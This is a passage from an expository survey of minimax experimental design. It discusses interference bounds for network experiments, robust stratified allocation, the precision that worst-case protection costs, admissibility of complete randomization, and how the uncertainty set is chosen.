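Three months earlier, Vardis Kandiros, Christopher Harshaw and Fredrik Sävje had published *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments*. They describe the problem with a conflict graph, which links two potential outcomes if no assignment can reveal both. If the experimenter assumes only that the average squared outcome is bounded, and everyone has d friends, their rates for the direct effect lie between √d/n and d/n. For the total effect, two people also conflict if they share a friend, so d becomes the number of people within two steps.

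Suppose each of 10,000 people has 50 friends and up to 2,500 people within two steps. Apart from constants, the direct effect is then as hard to estimate as it would be with between 200 and 1,400 unconnected people. For the total effect, the range is 4 to 200. These figures show only how the difficulty grows with the network, because the constants in the proven lower bounds are tiny, about one in a million for the bounds with the square root. The gap between the rates is partly unavoidable, because some networks with equal numbers of friends reach the lower rate and others reach the upper one.

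Karwa and Airoldi track which whole sets of outcomes can be observed together, instead of only which pairs can. This matters when an experimenter can treat only a few people. Suppose there is no interference and exactly 10 of 1,000 people get the treatment. Any two people's treated outcomes can be observed together, so the conflict graph is the same as with no restriction and gives a rate of 1/1,000. But no assignment reveals more than ten treated outcomes, and the true rate is 1/10 + 1/990, about a hundred times larger. Tracking sets is equivalent to tracking pairs under the full exposure mapping, which keeps every neighbour's treatment separate, when there is no limit on assignments.

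### When the assumed structure is wrong

In nearly all of these results, the adversary chooses the outcomes but has to respect a structure that the experimenter has specified.

| Result | What the experimenter must get right | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Switchback schedule | An upper limit on the carryover length | The size and form of the carryover |
| Pulse, wedge and double wedge designs | One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome | How long effects last, and their size and form |
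| Network bounds | Who can affect whom, and the exposure mapping | How exposure changes outcomes |

Including a link that doesn't exist in the network is safer than omitting a real one. Kandiros and colleagues show that adding links never lowers the minimax risk, because it only gives the adversary more patterns to choose from. A design for a network that includes some nonexistent friendships therefore keeps its guarantee, though the guarantee is weaker than necessary. If the experimenter leaves out a real friendship, the true outcomes may lie outside the uncertainty set, and the guarantee no longer applies. An exposure mapping that only counts treated friends has the same problem if one friend has more influence than the rest.

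Karwa and Airoldi let the adversary choose part of the structure in one of their problems. The experimenter knows that people belong to groups of equal size m but must assign treatments before learning who is in which group. The analyst learns the memberships later, for instance from contacts recorded during follow-up. By another relabelling argument, the experimenter loses nothing by drawing the number of treated people at random and then choosing that many people at random.

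Not knowing the groups raises the minimax risk for the total effect by a factor of roughly 2^m, where m is the group size, because random assignment rarely treats everyone in a group or no one. With 1,000 groups of five, the minimax risk is at most 0.004 if the experimenter knows the groups and between 0.004 and 0.064 otherwise. With 1,000 groups of ten, it is still at most 0.004 if the experimenter knows the groups, but at least 0.125 otherwise. For a direct effect measured while about half of a person's group gets treatment, the risk rises by a factor of only about √m when there are many groups, because random assignment often treats about half of a group.

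## What worst-case protection costs

Worst-case protection can have three drawbacks. If the model that seemed most likely turns out to be true, a design tailored to it would have given a more precise estimate. An experimenter who uses a worst-case criterion also compares designs on outcome patterns that may almost never occur, and so may reject a design that does better on the common ones. And the recommended design depends on the uncertainty set, which the experimenter often has to choose with little evidence.

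These costs need not occur together. Complete randomization is minimax over a symmetric set of any size, so an experimenter who is sure of the symmetry doesn't have to decide how large the set is. But it is much less precise than a balanced partition if outcomes turn out to be linear in the covariate.

### Precision lost when the favoured model is true

Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation*, study trials in one population that will guide decisions in another. The experimenter wants a separate effect estimate for each stratum, and weights its squared error by the stratum's share of the second population. Let qₖ be that share, ρₖ the stratum's share of the sample, and sₖ the sum of the standard deviations of its treated and untreated outcomes. If the experimenter splits each stratum between treatment and control by the Neyman allocation, the weighted mean squared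 error is the following index divided by the number of units:

variance index = Σ qₖsₖ²/ρₖ

Suppose there are two strata, both with s = 1, and the experimenter expects them to make up 90 and 10 percent of the population. If a share ρ of the sample comes from the large stratum, the index is 0.9/ρ + 0.1/(1 − ρ). As with the Neyman allocation, the index is smallest when 0.9/ρ² = 0.1/(1 − ρ)², so the large stratum should supply three times as many units as the small one. This tailored allocation has an index of 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6.

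Suppose the experimenter wants protection against every possible weighting. The worst weighting puts all the weight on the stratum with the smaller sample, so the best choice is two equal samples, which have an index of 2 whatever the weights are. This lowers the worst-case index from 4 to 2. But if the expected weights are right, the experimenter needs 125 units to match what the tailored allocation achieves with 100.

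Worst-case protection raises the index less when the set of possible weightings is narrower. If the experimenter knew the large stratum's share q, the lowest possible index would be (√q + √(1 − q))², which is highest when the shares are equal. The worst case is therefore the weighting in the set that is closest to equal, and the experimenter designs for it. For example, if the large stratum's share is at least 0.8, the worst case is a share of exactly 0.8, and the experimenter takes two thirds of the sample from that stratum because √0.8 is twice √0.2.

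| Smallest possible share of the large stratum | Sample taken from it | Worst case of the tailored allocation | Worst case of the robust allocation | Robust allocation if the expected weights are right | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% |

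The sacrifice for worst-case protection stops growing once the set includes equal shares. Regret is often a less cautious criterion than risk, but minimizing it over all weightings leads to equal samples here too.

Dang and colleagues define the "price of robustness" differently, as the rise in the guaranteed index. In the second row, the index rises from 1.60 to 1.80, or 12.5 percent. Most of this rise isn't due to caution, since even someone who knew that the shares were 0.8 and 0.2 couldn't get below 1.80. The last column of the table shows only what the experimenter gives up if the original guess was right.

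This loss of performance comes from judging the allocation by its worst case, not from uncertainty about the weights itself. The index is linear in the weights, so a Bayesian who is unsure of them needs only their averages. If those are 0.9 and 0.1, the tailored allocation is still best.

Protecting a small stratum can take a disproportionate share of the sample. An experimenter who expects nobody in the second stratum would take the whole sample from the first. Allowing for a 1 percent share in the second stratum moves 9 percent of the sample there, which raises the index by 10 percent if that stratum is empty.

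How much full protection raises the index also depends on how far the expected weights are from the least favourable ones. In a five-stratum example from Dang and colleagues, the two are close because the strata with the most variable outcomes are also the most common. The tailored allocation has an index of 42.87 if the expected weights are right and 48.86 in the worst case. Full protection guarantees 43.68, only 1.9 percent above 42.87. If the same five weights are assigned in reverse order, so that the most variable stratum is the rarest, the formulas give an increase of 63 percent.

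Guessing the weights and skipping the protection can give a worse design than ignoring the weights. Dang and colleagues conclude that it can't, based on a simulation of their five-stratum example in which they blended the true weights with equal ones. Even a design based entirely on equal weights had an error only 7 percent higher than one based on the true weights. But their conclusion holds only for errors that pull the weights toward equality. If the two-stratum experimenter has the shares backwards, the tailored allocation has an index of 3.73, compared with 2 for equal samples.

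### Outcome patterns that rarely occur

Suppose 64 units each have an outcome of 0 or 1, and treatment has no effect. The outcomes can form about 18 quintillion patterns, and a single partition has a squared error of 1 in exactly two of them. A minimax experimenter judges the partition by those two. The table compares the mean squared errors of two designs when every pattern is equally likely.

| Design | Average over patterns | Exceeded in at most 5% of patterns | Worst pattern |
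|---|---|---|---|
| Single partition | 0.016 | 0.063 | 1 |
| Complete randomization | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The single partition is 63 times as bad in the worst case, 4 times as bad by the measure in the middle column, and no worse on average. It would be better on average if the experimenter had chosen it to balance a useful covariate.

The middle column is an example of the tail criterion that Azriel and colleagues use to justify blocking. An earlier paper, *Harmonizing Fully Optimal Designs with Classic Randomization in Fixed Trial Experiments* (2018), proposes this criterion as less conservative than assuming the worst case. Balancing can make the error from observed covariates very small, but the error from unobserved covariates shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The last improvements in balance therefore barely lower the average error, but they make very large errors more likely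 because the assignment is less random.

*Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019) describes choosing a percentile as buying insurance. At 95 percent, the experimenter insures against the worst 5 percent of experiments. Higher percentiles cover rarer events, and near 100 percent only more randomness helps. Using a percentile requires a probability distribution for the unobserved influences, which the minimax approach does not need. Assuming that all patterns of these influences are equally likely favors the single partition, because it rules out a hidden trait that lines up with that partition.

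Experimenters can also compare procedures pattern by pattern. One procedure dominates another if its mean squared error is never higher and is lower for at least one pattern. A procedure is admissible if nothing dominates it. A dominated procedure is hard to defend under any weighting of the patterns, since some other procedure is always at least as good.

In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono and colleagues prove that complete randomization with the difference in means is admissible for yes-or-no outcomes and any even number of units, four or more. It also dominates two common procedures that assign each unit by a separate coin flip, one using the difference in means and the other dividing each group's total by the group's expected size.

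The proof of admissibility starts with patterns in which treatment changes every unit's outcome, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Every unit's midpoint is then 1/2, so the difference in means has no error under complete randomization, and a dominating procedure can't have any either. Any possible set of results is consistent with such a pattern, so the dominating procedure must use the centred estimator from the earlier section on bounded outcomes. Under complete randomization, this estimator equals the difference in means.

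The rival can then differ only in its design. Its error depends on how often each pair of units shares a group, which is recorded in the matrix Q. Putting two units together less often lowers the error if both always have an outcome of 1, but raises it if one always has 1 and the other always has 0. So any change to Q that lowers the error for some patterns of outcomes raises it for others.

The same argument shows that coin flips with the centred estimator are admissible, and so is the minimax procedure, which combines coin flips with the nonlinear estimator. Admissibility therefore leaves three candidates, and *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded* gives exact mean squared errors for two of them. Let e be the share of units that treatment does not affect. Let ℓ be the share that always have an outcome of 1, minus the share that always have an outcome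 of 0.

complete randomization, difference in means: (e − ℓ²)/(n − 1)

coin flips, centred estimator: e/n

Coin flips are better only when ℓ² is below e/n, which means that the numbers of units that always succeed and always fail are nearly equal. The next table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for 100 patients whom the treatment does not affect. The last column is approximate. It uses the minimax risk because a treatment that affects nobody is one of the nonlinear estimator's worst cases.

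| Patients who recover | Complete randomization, difference in means | Coin flips, centred estimator | Coin flips, nonlinear estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 70 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 95 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Complete randomization beats the minimax procedure when more than about 77 percent or fewer than about 23 percent of patients recover. This is a serious drawback because many trials study rare events. In a trial where 5 percent of patients have a heart attack, the minimax guarantee mostly protects against a heart attack rate near one half.

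Sudijono and colleagues calculated which of the three candidates has the lowest error on the largest share of patterns, which depends on how the patterns are weighted. When every pattern counts equally, the minimax procedure has the lowest error on nearly all of them once n is large. Equal weighting means that each unit is independently and equally likely to be helped, harmed, always successful or always unsuccessful. With 100 units, the average effect is therefore usually within 7 percentage points of zero, where shrinking the estimate works well.

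They also tried giving equal weight to every combination of the numbers of units of each type, of which there are 176,851 for 100 units. The combination in which all 100 patients always recover then counts as much as the one with 25 units of each type, although the first corresponds to a single pattern and the second to about 10⁵⁷. Under this weighting, complete randomization wins most often. Neither weighting describes what trials are usually like, and counting wins doesn't measure how large they are.

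The unbiased procedures do relatively better when the effect is larger. Hull finds that with 1,000 units, the nonlinear estimator is never worse than the centred one if the average effect is zero, but the centred one is better if the effect is 25 percentage points. An experimenter can use such calculations before a trial. Suppose a trial will have 100 patients, of whom 20 percent are forecast to recover without treatment and 30 percent with it. Then ℓ is −0.5 and e is between 0.5 and 0.9. The root mean squared error is between 5.0 and 8.1 points for complete randomization with the difference in means, and between 7.1 and 9.5 points for coin flips with the centred estimator. Complete randomization has the lower error at every value of e between 0.5 and 0.9.

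The minimax procedure also has an advantage in confidence intervals. To build an interval, Sudijono and colleagues run a randomization test of each possible set of individual effects and keep the sets that the test doesn't reject. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest average effect among those sets, and it has at least the stated coverage in samples of any size. The longest expected interval over all patterns is shorter for the minimax procedure than for the other two, but this worst-case comparison doesn't show which interval is shorter in an ordinary trial. The minimax interval can also take far more computing, because the number of tests may grow as n⁴ instead of n log n. For now, Sudijono and colleagues think their results justify continuing to use complete randomization with the difference in means, and they suggest the minimax procedure mainly for small effects and trials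 of up to a few hundred people.

### The judgment behind the uncertainty set

Minimax reasoning requires a judgment about which states of the world matter enough to include in the set, even though it appeals to people who don't want to assign probabilities to those states. The design offers no protection against states left out of the set, and a state in the set can determine the design however improbable it is.

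In the example with two strata, the judgment amounts to choosing a prior. An experimenter whose best guess for the large stratum's share is 0.9, and who thinks it is at least 0.8, takes the same sample as a Bayesian whose prior mean is 0.8. If she lowers the limit to 0.7, she takes the sample for a prior mean of 0.7, although her best guess is still 0.9. The sample depends on the limit rather than the best guess, and most people have thought much less carefully about the limit.

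In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims made a related objection to research on monetary policy. Economists were taking the worst case over the coefficients of simple, nearly linear models. Sims thought two other uncertainties mattered much more: whether inflation affects output in the long run, and whether falling prices could escape a central bank's control. The economists had built assumptions about both into their models. He warned that talk of robustness could draw attention away from uncertainties that are hard to model.

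Similarly, a trial may have the best possible guarantee over every pattern of outcomes between 0 and 1 and still give a badly wrong answer because treated patients passed the drug to untreated ones. The guarantee assumes this doesn't happen. Experimenters usually choose ellipsoids, intervals and symmetric sets at least partly because they keep the mathematics manageable, so the set they choose may not reflect the most serious risks.

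One reply is to report the results for a range of sets, as in the table of sampling shares, to show whether the choice of set matters. In the five-stratum example, the loss from even complete protection is 1.9 percent, so the experimenter can choose it without settling on a set. With two strata, the loss ranges from zero to 25 percent, and someone still has to choose a row because the experiment can use only one allocation. The range also covers only doubt about the population shares, not the possibility that the effect within each stratum differs between the two populations.

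Researchers can sometimes set the limits from past data. If the estimate of 90 percent came from a random sample of 100 people, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 96 percent, and the loss from protecting over that interval is about 1.3 percent. With 400 people, the loss is 0.4 percent. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. If the population might change before anyone uses the results, researchers can't tell from old data how large the change will be.

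Pilot data can also miss rare cases that matter a lot. Dang and colleagues simulated an online shop where a few customers in one group place orders of around $1,000, and used a pilot of 5,000 people to estimate how much spending varies in each group. Some pilots contained none of the large orders, so the plug-in allocation gave too few units to that group. In the worst of 150 simulated trials, its weighted squared error was 152, compared with 10 for equal samples and 2.3 for an allocation based on the true variances. A more cautious version, which limits the influence of extreme pilot values and pulls each group's estimate toward an overall figure, had a worst error of 3.8. But the experimenter has to decide how strongly to pull the estimates, and the pilot data are little help in choosing.

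Another option is to give some weight to a prior and the rest to the worst case, as Banerjee and colleagues do for an experimenter with a sceptical audience. In the two-stratum example, putting 20 percent of the weight on the worst of all possible weightings means taking 62 percent of the sample from the large stratum, at a loss of about 8 percent. Any weight above about 44 percent leads to equal samples, the same as complete caution, so an even mixture is not a compromise. The weight has no natural scale, and the experimenter has to defend it in addition to the prior and the set.

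Experimenters may find it easier to state an acceptable loss. They can do this with the Gram–Schmidt Walk by capping the worst-case error at 1/φ times the minimax value, and with Wiens's method by setting a limit on bias. The two-stratum experimenter could accept an index at most 5 percent above the tailored one if the expected weights are right. The most protective allocation within that limit takes 64 percent of the sample from the large stratum and lowers the worst case from 4 to 2.8. Lowering it further, to 2, would put the index 25 percent above the tailored one, so most of the increase comes from the second reduction.

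Capping the loss at 5 percent is the most practical of the four replies because a research partner can understand it more easily than a radius or a mixing weight. It still relies on the favoured model to measure the loss and on a set to define the protection, and it provides no basis for choosing 5 percent rather than 10.

Sims would use the minimax calculation as a shortcut to a prior that people can compare with what they believe. For two strata and complete ignorance, that prior has an expected share of one half for each stratum. An experimenter who is fairly sure that one stratum's share is 90 percent should reject it, but might accept an expected share of 80 percent after some thought. The final decision then depends on the experimenter's own beliefs, which were also the starting point of Kasy's argument against randomization. This approach doesn't help people who distrust those beliefs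 or who have to satisfy others with different ones.
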